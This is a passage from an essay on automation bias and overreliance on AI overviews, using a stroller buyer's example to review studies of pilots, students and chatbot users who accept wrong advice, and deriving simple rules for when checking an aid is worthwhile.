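This trade-off is excellent for the buyer if the 20 criteria are about equally important, but bad if the missing one determines whether she can use the product at all, as the flat recline did. She now knows about cup holders, fabric and resale value, but is only a third as likely to find out that her baby can't use the seat.

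Before she reads the overview, however, she doesn't know whether it will contain the decisive criterion. Let *q* be the chance that it does. She is more likely to consider that criterion with the overview than without it if *q·a* + (1 − *q*)*·b* is greater than *m*, which means that

*q* > (*m* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

With the same invented values, the threshold is 0.20 ÷ 0.65, or about 31%. If overviews include the decisive criterion 95% of the time, they are well above this threshold. Someone who reads them before all her purchases should therefore be much better off overall, although she will do worse in the few cases where the decisive criterion is missing, and she won't be able to tell which cases those are.

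The threshold matters more to people with unusual needs, which overviews are more likely to leave out. But many of them know what they need. A couple with twins will look for a double stroller whether or not the overview mentions twins, so for them *b* is close to 1. The danger is greatest for needs readers don't know they have, which are common with a first baby.

The invented value of *b* may be too pessimistic. On the simulated flight, the chance of noticing a silent event fell from 97% to 59%, or by about two fifths. For unmarked cancers, the chance of a recall fell from 46% to 21%, or by just over half. Similar falls would reduce the chance of considering an unlisted criterion from 30% to between 14% and 18%. Criteria that a model leaves out are also likely to be obscure ones that fewer than 30% of readers would have found by themselves. In that case the overview does less damage, but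 readers are still no more likely to consider those criteria.

The true value of *b* barely affects the total. If *b* were zero, meaning readers never considered an unlisted criterion, the share of criteria they considered would fall by only half a percentage point. An experiment that measures how many criteria people know after reading an overview could therefore show a large benefit without revealing the omission errors.

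### Selenite's readers

The experiment closest to the stroller buyer's situation has this limitation. Liu and colleagues tested whether Selenite helped people understand an unfamiliar topic. They gave 12 people two tasks each, one about strollers and one about robot vacuums. For each task, participants read two long comparison articles and wrote down the criteria that seemed important, with reasons, as if preparing to explain the subject to a friend. Everyone did one task with Selenite and the other without.

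With Selenite, participants wrote down an average of 12.9 valid criteria, compared with 6.8 without it. They recorded 73.0% of the criteria in the researchers' reference list, compared with 30.4%. They also finished in 14 minutes instead of 22. The criteria averages imply reference lists of 17 or 18 criteria, fewer than the 22 and 23 the researchers had compiled for the two topics, probably because the researchers counted only criteria from the two assigned articles.

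The gain is large and similar to the rise from 30% to 72% in the invented example. But Selenite's lists for strollers and robot vacuums contained every criterion in the researchers' reference lists. With *r* equal to 1, the second half of the formula disappears, and the 73% measures only the share of the listed criteria that people took up. Because the lists omitted nothing by the study's own standard, the study could not show whether participants would have overlooked missing criteria.

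The score also favored Selenite because its list was in a sidebar while participants wrote, and anyone who copied the whole list would have achieved perfect recall. Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking for reasons and discarding criteria that had no support in the articles, but Selenite's paragraph labels let participants find that support at a glance. The results show that people with the list could write down more criteria, but not that they would have remembered them a week later or bought a better stroller, since nobody had to choose one.

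Liu and colleagues warned that readers might treat an incomplete list as an anchor and then overlook information that was on the page but not on the list. They therefore tested how complete the lists were, which is useful but does not measure *b*. They could have measured it with an experiment like the fault-tree study by Fischhoff and his colleagues. Half the participants would receive an article that mentions the flat recline and a list that omits it, and the other half would receive only the article. The difference between the groups in how many people wrote down the flat recline would be the effect of leaving it off the list.

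### Summaries that give one side

An overview can also cover the material under each heading selectively. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by showing 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four publicly debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, one that emphasized harms, or no summary. Participants then rated their attitude to the issue, how likely they were to act on it, and their support for related policies.

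People who read about benefits had more favorable attitudes than people who saw no summary, and people who read about harms had less favorable ones. Each shift was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, so about 60% of the people who read about benefits would be more favorable than the average person who saw no summary. Because the shifts were in opposite directions, the choice between the two summaries moved attitudes by about half a standard deviation.

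The evidence for the other effects comes almost entirely from summaries of harms, which also lowered people's intentions to act and their support for policies by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. The researchers still count both effects as confirmed for AI summaries in general, because their main test combined the two kinds of summary.

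Summaries of benefits influenced attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if knowledgeable people can think of the harms themselves. Summaries of harms did not show this pattern. Summaries at the top of the page, where Google puts its AI Overviews, shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have a significantly greater effect on intentions or policy support.

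It is hard to tell how much of this comes from omission, because a summary that emphasizes benefits mentions some things and plays down others, and either could have changed people's minds. Comparing it with a summary that gave equal space to both sides would help to separate the two effects. The participants also had little reason to look further, since the researchers had chosen the topics and made up the pages. A parent about to spend several hundred dollars on a stroller might well scroll past the summary to read more.

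## Accepting what the aid gets wrong

False statements are easier to check than missing items are to find, but people still accept many false statements. Students in Skitka's study followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions in simulated flights, and people with far more training have made similar errors.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), pilots faced an engine emergency in a flight simulator. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine, but the ordinary instruments showed that the problem was in the other. Of the pilots with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

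The paper group's error rate roughly indicates how many pilots would have made the mistake anyway. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the electronic checklist accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points, or two-thirds of the wrong shutdowns in the electronic group.

Six years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who were used to highly computerized cockpits. The pilots missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. When they received a false warning of an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. None of these signs was present, but 67% of the pilots later remembered signs confirming the warning.

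The shutdowns alone are weak evidence of misplaced trust. Ignoring a real fire is usually much worse than flying with one fewer engine, so a pilot who doubted the warning might still have acted on it. But caution can't explain the 1992 result, because both the checklist and the instruments pointed to an engine that needed shutting down. It doesn't explain the false memories either, because a pilot who acted from caution should have remembered seeing only the warning.

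The false memories also make it risky to rely on people's reports of whether they checked. A buyer who says she looked up the folded size may be remembering it from the overview.

### Three routes to the same mistake

The buyer may never have checked the claim about lockers, or she may have found the dimensions and trusted the claim over them. She may also have looked at the dimensions without noticing that they were too large. She buys the same stroller in each case, so we can't tell from her choice what went wrong.

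Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated these routes with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Engineering students spent several hours learning to supervise it. When a part such as an oxygen valve failed, an alarm came on and an aid displayed a diagnosis. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings. The software logged every click and showed each reading for ten seconds. Verifying a simple fault required two readings, and a harder one required three or four. For the hardest faults, students also had to operate a control and see how the system responded. The researchers warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

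In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed something odd, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

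To find out what such students had noticed, Manzey's group ran a second experiment with 88 people. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
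- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Poor memory is unlikely to explain the four, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had the same trouble. Three of the four who had accepted it said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, they seem to have remembered what they expected to see.

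Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is, but the experiment does show that opening the right source is not enough to catch an error. A buyer who believes that compact strollers fit in lockers may glance at "60 cm" on the manufacturer's page, feel that she has checked, and become more confident in her mistaken belief.

### When the conflict is in plain view

People might accept a computer's wrong advice because they discount conflicting evidence or because they never notice it. If they discount it, they should still favor the computer when shown the evidence directly. Otherwise, the preference should disappear. Skitka tested this with three sets of written scenarios.

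In one set, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which covered every combination of computer reliability (90%, 80% or 50%), gauge reliability (the same three levels) and distance to the nearest airport (close or far).

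The students sided with the computer in about half of the choices. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka found the same balance among 69 students who imagined a warning in a car and 61 who imagined one in a nuclear power plant. She concluded that people in her flight simulator had probably acted without checking the gauges, rather than weighing them and rejecting them.

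The averages hide some differences between people. In the airplane story, students most often sided with the computer in either about two thirds or about one third of their choices, so some people may discount other evidence in favor of a computer while others do the reverse. The scenarios also can't show whether people fail to look at conflicting information or look at it without taking it in, because the text described the conflict and the students had to show that they understood it.

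Discounting may be more common among readers of overviews than in these studies. Skitka told her students exactly how reliable both sources were, but the stroller buyer has no such figures. If the manufacturer's page contradicts the overview, she may think carefully about the contradiction and still reject the page, which is the better source.

Students also tended to act in the car and power plant scenarios, where one source indicated a problem that required action and the other indicated that all was well. In the power plant, they trusted the source indicating that a shutdown was needed about equally often whether it was the computer (68% of choices) or the gauges (69%). In the car, they preferred to stop if they were in a safe neighborhood, where stopping had little downside, but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

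This matters for the simulator experiments because the aid usually prompted students to act when the gauges indicated no need to. Some of the students who followed it may have preferred doing something to doing nothing. By the same reasoning, readers of an overview would accept a false warning about a stroller more readily than a false reassurance, as long as other strollers are easy to find. Such a warning would make them pass up a good option but seldom put them in danger. The claim about lockers was a reassurance, so a preference for acting doesn't explain why the buyer believed it.

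### Facts, conclusions and recommendations

An overview might mislead people less than a cockpit aid because it doesn't tell them what to do. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support this idea.

Sarter and Schroeder studied how pilots respond when ice forms on an aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Pilots with either aid did better than pilots with none when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. The aid that recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong. Pilots followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

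Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in command and control decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best option.

Manzey's group expected to find the same thing in their first experiment but did not. They gave students three aids. The first showed only a diagnosis, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third and most advanced also carried out those actions once the student agreed. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students with the first aid, 50% with the second and 36% with the third.

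These differences could easily be chance. With 14 students in each group, two groups would have had to differ by nearly 40 percentage points to rule that out. There is also reason to expect little difference, because even the simplest aid included a diagnosis based on the readings, and the error was in that diagnosis. Students who believed that a valve was leaking knew from their training how to repair it, so listing the steps was convenient but did not make the diagnosis more persuasive.

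Students with the most advanced aid accepted its diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds instead of 28, and skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults. More automation therefore reduced their checking somewhat but did not measurably increase their errors.

For overviews, these experiments suggest that a neutral comparison of strollers should mislead readers less than a named best choice. Arithmetic gives a further reason. Suppose that a buyer scores two strollers on several criteria, as in the earlier table, and that with correct marks the better one leads by *m*. A false statement gives the other stroller *e* extra marks on a criterion with weight *w*. The error changes her choice only if

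*w* × *e* > *m*.

In that table, the compact model beat the full-size one by 29 to 26 on the four listed criteria, with nine marks for weight and folding. If it deserved only seven of those marks, it would still win by 27 to 26, but if it deserved only five, it would lose by 26 to 25. A false recommendation, by contrast, leads any reader who follows it to the wrong choice, however far apart the strollers' scores are.

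A neutral overview loses its advantage over a recommendation when one criterion is a requirement. If the stroller has to fit in the locker, fit outweighs every other criterion, so a false sentence about it does as much damage as a wrong recommendation.

The experiment with the life-support system also suggests that whether an aid draws a conclusion for its users matters more than whether it offers information or a recommendation. A buyer who reads "Folds to 60 by 45 by 30 cm" still has to compare those dimensions with her airline's limits, and she may notice a problem while doing so. "Fits in an overhead locker" gives her the conclusion, as the diagnosis did for the students. Much of an overview may consist of such conclusions, even if it doesn't recommend a product.

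Researchers could test this directly by showing the same error to three groups of readers, as a measurement to one, a conclusion to another and a recommendation to the third, and counting how many in each group buy the wrong stroller.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people accept wrong answers from a language model. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

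In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried to solve seven puzzles in a laboratory. Two thirds could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants had no reference source, but they could check an answer by working through the puzzle themselves.

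They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot were wrong more than half the time. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. So of every 80 wrong answers that people followed, the chatbot probably caused about 27, and people would have got the other 53 wrong without it.

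With equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the chatbot, people with access to it still did better on average, solving about 51% of the puzzles compared with 46% for people without it. A right answer raised the share solved by 25.2 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3, so access was worthwhile if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3)).

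People did not seem to notice how often the aid was wrong. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 73% of the time. They still followed 58% of wrong answers when the researchers paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

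Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They counted every time a participant followed a wrong AI answer as surrender. But that count would include someone who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed. Their experiments recorded people's answers but, unlike Manzey's, did not trace how people reached them.

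### Questions about videos

The stroller buyer can't work out an airline's size limits by thinking. She has to look them up. Participants in an experiment by Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, also had to look up their answers. The researchers asked 917 people in the United States and Britain factual questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was which gallery the thieves had broken into. Each answer was in a short online video that participants could open at any time. Some participants had videos of less than a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes.

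About a third of the participants had no AI assistant. The others could question an assistant that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had access to the videos. For some of them, the assistant was honest throughout. For the rest, it was honest for two rounds of three questions, then the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the last round. More than 90% of its answers in that round were wrong.

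In the last round with the deceptive assistant, people gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of their answers about long ones without watching the part that contained the answer. Only about 20% of those answers were correct, roughly 30 percentage points below the accuracy of people who had no assistant and had not watched the relevant part either. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5.

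Participants who did watch the relevant part scored only five to nine points lower than people who had no assistant. This suggests that most of the errors came from not watching. It is weaker evidence that watching protects people from wrong advice, because participants chose whether to watch. Many who watched also never asked the assistant anything, so it could not have misled them.

Some people did become suspicious of the deceptive assistant. For short videos, participants asked the assistant and then checked the video on 16% of questions when it was deceptive, compared with 8% when it was honest. For long videos, the shares were 14% and 10%. Even so, most people who received a wrong answer did not take the minute or so needed to check it.

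Møller and colleagues stress that people had come to trust the assistant before it began to deceive them. Their results therefore apply to a reliable source that becomes unreliable without warning, and they don't show how people would treat an assistant that had been wrong from the start.

### From right answers to good choices

The experiments differ in how often the aid was wrong and how hard it was to check.

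| Task | Wrong advice | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 6 of 94 messages | Look at a gauge or map on the same screen | Students followed 65% |
| Engine emergency | One recommendation | Read the engine instruments | 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine, against 25% with paper |
| Life-support system, first experiment | One diagnosis, after 18 correct ones | Open a few readings | 43% of students accepted it |
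| Puzzles, first experiment | About half of the answers | Work out the answer | People followed 80% of those they asked for |
| Videos | Over 90% of answers in the last round | Watch up to five minutes of video | About 80% of answers were wrong when people had not watched the relevant part |

The percentages in the last column show that people accept many errors even when checking takes seconds. Checking the claim about lockers would take the buyer several minutes and two websites. The percentages measure different things, so they can't show which aid was the most misleading.

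But all of these tasks had a right answer, and choosing a stroller usually doesn't. A chatbot's answer to a puzzle completes the task, whereas a buyer who reads an overview still has to decide how much she cares about price or comfort. Her own preferences can also give her a second chance to reject bad advice, which people solving the bat-and-ball puzzle don't get. If she dislikes the compact model when she pushes it around the shop, she won't buy it, whatever the overview said about lockers.

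The results therefore apply best to the individual facts in an overview. Whether a stroller fits in a locker and which gallery the thieves entered are both questions of fact, and a reader could accept a wrong answer to either in the same way. The results are much less informative about whether she will accept what the overview presents as important, because there is no answer key for that.

Puzzles could also make people seem better at resisting errors than they are. Participants had all the information they needed to find the right answer, but a first-time parent can't deduce an airline's rules. On the other hand, the chatbot's errors were unusually tempting because Shaw and Nave chose the wrong answers that people find most natural. An overview's errors vary, and some will look strange enough to make a reader stop.

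### Can common sense catch a false criterion?

Liu and colleagues, who built Selenite, expected that readers would recognize a false criterion by common sense. Their study could not test this, because they saw no sign that GPT-4 had invented irrelevant criteria.

They are probably right about criteria that have nothing to do with the product. If an overview advised the stroller buyer to compare engine power, she would ignore it. But the newer experiments used plausible errors, and common sense gave little protection against those. In the puzzles, common sense pointed to the wrong answer. In the questions about the Louvre, the wrong gallery would have sounded as sensible as the right one.

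A false criterion can be plausible too. Suppose an overview presented the number of wheels as the best guide to a stroller's safety. A reader who knew little about strollers would have no reason to doubt it, and might reject a safe three-wheeled model.

Common sense helps readers least when a false statement appears under a sensible heading. "Foldability" is a good criterion, so the heading would give the buyer no reason to doubt the sentence about lockers beneath it.

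## Why people stop checking, and when that is reasonable

People often accept an aid's errors even when checking would be quick. Parasuraman and Manzey's review lists three proposed reasons.

One reason people stop checking is to save effort. Following an aid is easier than working through the evidence, so they follow it whenever that seems good enough. Another reason is that they credit the machine with authority, as though a computer must know more than they do. They may also share responsibility with it. People tend to pull less hard on a rope in a group than they would alone, and someone working with an aid may likewise leave part of the job to it.

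Of the reasons people stop checking, effort has the best evidence. In their first life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues recorded how much of the necessary checking students did before accepting a correct diagnosis. Students completed 97.6% of the steps for the faults that were quickest to check, 93.1% for harder ones and 91.1% for the hardest. These differences are small, but the researchers had told everyone to check every diagnosis, an instruction people at home don't get.

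The computer's authority is a less convincing explanation. Skitka's student participants showed no general preference for a computer over equally reliable gauges, and those in her flight simulator underrated their aid. Shared responsibility is hard to separate from effort, because someone who leaves part of the job to an aid also has less work to do.

Respect for computers and a sense of shared blame may not be needed to explain the main complacency effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulation of a person working with automation, built as a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic effect without including either attitude, though that doesn't prove that people work the same way.

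### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention. They argue that people have a limited amount of it and shift it from anything that seems to run by itself to work that needs them.

Much of the support comes from an experiment with a simple flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

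People using an automated routine with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Deferring to a machine, or leaving the responsibility to it, doesn't by itself explain why people missed failures, because they should then also have missed them when they had nothing else to do. Saving effort fits the results better, as long as neglecting other tasks counts as a downside of checking. The group whose machine performed steadily included people whose machine was always poor, so steady performance seems to relax people even when it isn't good.

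Manzey and colleagues describe how a decline in checking could reinforce itself. Each time an aid is right, its user trusts it a little more and checks a little less. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which encourages the user to skip the next one. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and the researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

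Professionals show the same pattern. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working without it. The researchers also tracked eye movements, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than without it.

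Looking more often would not have been enough for everyone. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Duley and colleagues laid the monitoring display over the steering task, and people still missed failures even though they could hardly avoid looking at the display. In another study that Manzey's group cites, pilots looked at the indicator for their flight management system's mode and still got the mode wrong. People can look at a display without paying attention to it, which would also explain why the students who opened every reading could not report what it showed.

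Divided attention explains missed errors better in monitoring than in reading, because a buyer reading an overview has no second task to do at the same time. Shaw and Nave's participants had only puzzles to solve, yet they followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. For readers of overviews, checking competes mainly with other ways to spend the evening, so the effort it takes probably matters more than a shortage of attention in the moment.

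### When failures are rare

Most experiments contain far more failures than a good modern system would. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to real use. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that made only two errors between them: a miss, in which the automation failed to report something, and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

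People can catch a false alarm by checking where it directs them, but a miss gives them no reason to look anywhere. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a similar difference among 96 people, who overlooked misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms. They also overlooked more failures when they were busier.

The evidence is mixed on whether people watch a poor system more closely than a good one. When 96 people used displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, they divided their attention about equally among them and caught failures at about the same rate on each. By contrast, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment in which people showed little over-reliance on an unreliable fault-detection system, and suggests that the low reliability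 may be the reason.

### After the first failure

Manzey's second experiment tested whether seeing the aid fail once restores vigilance. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the very start, and all of them received one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail (4.5%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

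The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, they kept checking, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure.

A longer run of success made no clear difference. Six students accepted the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five students did so after 20. Students who had never seen the aid fail made fewer errors after the longer run, three instead of six, but these numbers are too small to prove much. Parasuraman's participants got worse within 20 minutes, so most of the decline may happen early.

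Other experiments give less reason for optimism. In the 1993 experiment, people whose routine was constantly poor must have seen it fail many times. Shaw and Nave's participants got feedback after each puzzle and still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Part of the explanation may be that people have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. In Manzey's simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon noticed the mistake. In Sibley and colleagues' study, trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among people who did not, for whom an error had the same effect as a success. Noticing can't be the whole explanation, since Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback on their errors. But checking a puzzle answer means solving the puzzle, which is harder than opening another reading.

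Readers rarely get a warning when an overview is wrong. A buyer who reads that a stroller will fit in the overhead locker may not find out that it doesn't until she is at the boarding gate five months later, when she has forgotten where she read it. If she blames the airline, she'll trust the next overview just as much.

### Moray's objection

So far, missing a failure has counted as evidence that someone was not paying enough attention. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, thought this was unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes him and Toshiyuki Inagaki arguing that calling behavior complacent means blaming operators for failing to detect signals.

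Their point is partly mathematical. Someone watching several instruments can only look at each from time to time, and should look at the reliable ones less often. Suppose a gauge stays in its red zone for ten seconds, as in Skitka's simulator, and a pilot looks at it every 20 seconds because steering needs the rest of her attention. She will miss about half of the events however conscientious she is. Looking twice as often would catch them all, but it might cause steering errors that matter more. She is therefore biased only if she checks less often than is optimal, and a count of missed events can't establish that.

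*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier research, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, which suggests that they were doing something wrong. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

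Students in the life-support experiment also seem to have cut back on checking sensibly. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones.

Moray's objection is good, and it makes many of the older results harder to interpret. But it doesn't excuse the students who opened the essential readings without taking them in, because they spent the time a check requires and got almost none of its protection.

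### A rule for when to check

A reader can estimate her own optimum from four quantities. Let

- *q* be the chance that the overview has a particular flaw that would affect her decision,
- *d* the chance that a given check finds the flaw if it is there,
- *L* the loss she avoids by finding it in time, and
- *c* the cost of the check in time and effort.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *q·L*. If she does, she still suffers the loss when the flaw exists and the check misses it, which gives *q*(1 − *d*)*L*, and she also pays *c*. Checking is better when

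*q·d·L* > *c*.

An estimate of the effort of checking should include more than reading time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people choosing whether to work alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it, and it counts the effort of correcting a wrong answer as part of the burden of verification. The rule also assumes that checking never leads the reader to reject a true statement, which could easily happen if the reader checks it against an outdated web page.

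People already reason somewhat like this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of working through a task themselves, and that they take more care over an email to their boss because a mistake would be embarrassing. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people deal with false statements by language models, one participant said they were more likely to check an answer when an error would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it themselves. The impact corresponds to *L*, and an illogical answer is a reason to raise *q*.

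Now suppose the overview links to the manufacturer's page beside its claim about overhead lockers. The claim covers every stroller with "compact" in its name, so the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is wrong about hers. She can compare the folded dimensions with her airline's limits in five minutes, which would expose an error three times in four. If the claim is wrong, she will lose $100 by reselling the stroller. She values her time at $20 an hour.

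The check is worth 0.20 × 0.75 × $100, or $15, and costs her $1.67. It would be worth making even if the chance of an error were 2.3%.

She might also worry that the overview omits a criterion that would change her choice. Suppose the chance of this is 5%, and missing the criterion would cost her $300 for a second stroller. An hour of reading buying guides would have only a 20% chance of revealing it, because guides often share the same gaps and she might not see why the crucial sentence matters. The search is worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $300, or $3, and costs $20.

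| Check | *q* | *d* | *L* | Value (*q·d·L*) | Cost (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source for the claim about lockers | 20% | 75% | $100 | $15.00 | $1.67 |
| Read buying guides for an hour to find a missing criterion | 5% | 20% | $300 | $3.00 | $20.00 |
| Phone her sister for ten minutes and ask what the list lacks | 5% | 60% | $300 | $9.00 | $3.33 |

All these numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. An upright seat can endanger a newborn, and if the buyer put the loss above $2,000, the hour of reading would be worth it. The last row also shows that looking for gaps can work. Asking the buyer's sister is quicker than using a search engine because she has used a stroller with a newborn and knows what was difficult.

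The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each, so spending five minutes checking every claim in one of them would take more than an hour. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of long-term users of language models, concludes that the tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. A sensible reader will check the two or three claims that could change her decision and leave the rest.

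### Why careful readers skip the search for gaps

The buyer could follow the rule exactly and still buy the wrong stroller. At a 5% risk, 95 of every 100 buyers in her position lose nothing by skipping the hour of reading. She would be one of the other five, and she probably would not have found the missing criterion even if she had spent the hour reading.

People also get discouraged from looking for omissions because they rarely find any. With the numbers above, checking a doubtful claim exposes an error about once in seven tries, which is often enough to feel useful, but an hour of looking for a missing criterion succeeds once in 100 tries. Someone who spent an evening looking before every large purchase might never find one.

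Searching for omissions and finding none isn't very reassuring either. If the buyer checks the claim about lockers and finds no error, the chance that it is wrong falls from 20% to about 6%. If she reads guides for an hour and finds no missing criterion, the chance that one exists falls only from 5% to 4%. She has no natural stopping point, and a second hour would be almost as justified as the first.

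Nothing prompts her to start checking, either. Another participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* followed gut instinct and checked answers that seemed strange. This can catch a false statement that looks odd, but not a missing criterion.

### When a reasonable reader chooses worse

Skipping a check can be best for the reader and still make the decision worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of people who receive AI advice and then decide how much effort to put into their own research. With the advice, they can do so much less research that their final choices are worse, even though they respond to it optimally.

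For example, suppose a buyer is choosing between two strollers, and the right one is worth $100 more to her than the wrong one. With no information, she has a 50% chance of picking the right one. Research that costs her $30 would raise the chance to 90%. That gains her $40 on average, which is more than the research costs, so she does it.

With an overview that is right 80% of the time, the same research would raise her chance of picking the right stroller only from 80% to 90%. That improvement is worth $10, less than the effort of the research, so she skips it. She picks the right stroller less often than she would have without the overview, 80% of the time instead of 90%, but she is better off by $20 on average because she saves $30 of effort and loses $10 in the quality of her choice.

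A stroller buyer may be happy to save the effort of checking an overview if she risks only her own money. Skipping the check is harder to defend when someone else would bear the loss, such as the baby who sits in the stroller or a patient whose doctor reads an overview of treatments.

The rule also depends on the reader's estimate of *q*, which her experience can bias. Suppose 20% of claims like the one about lockers are wrong but she notices only a tenth of the errors. She will estimate that about 2% are wrong, just below the 2.3% at which the five-minute check becomes worthwhile. She will then stop checking, which is reasonable given her estimate, even though the check's expected benefit is nine times what would justify spending the five minutes. Once she stops, she will notice even fewer errors.

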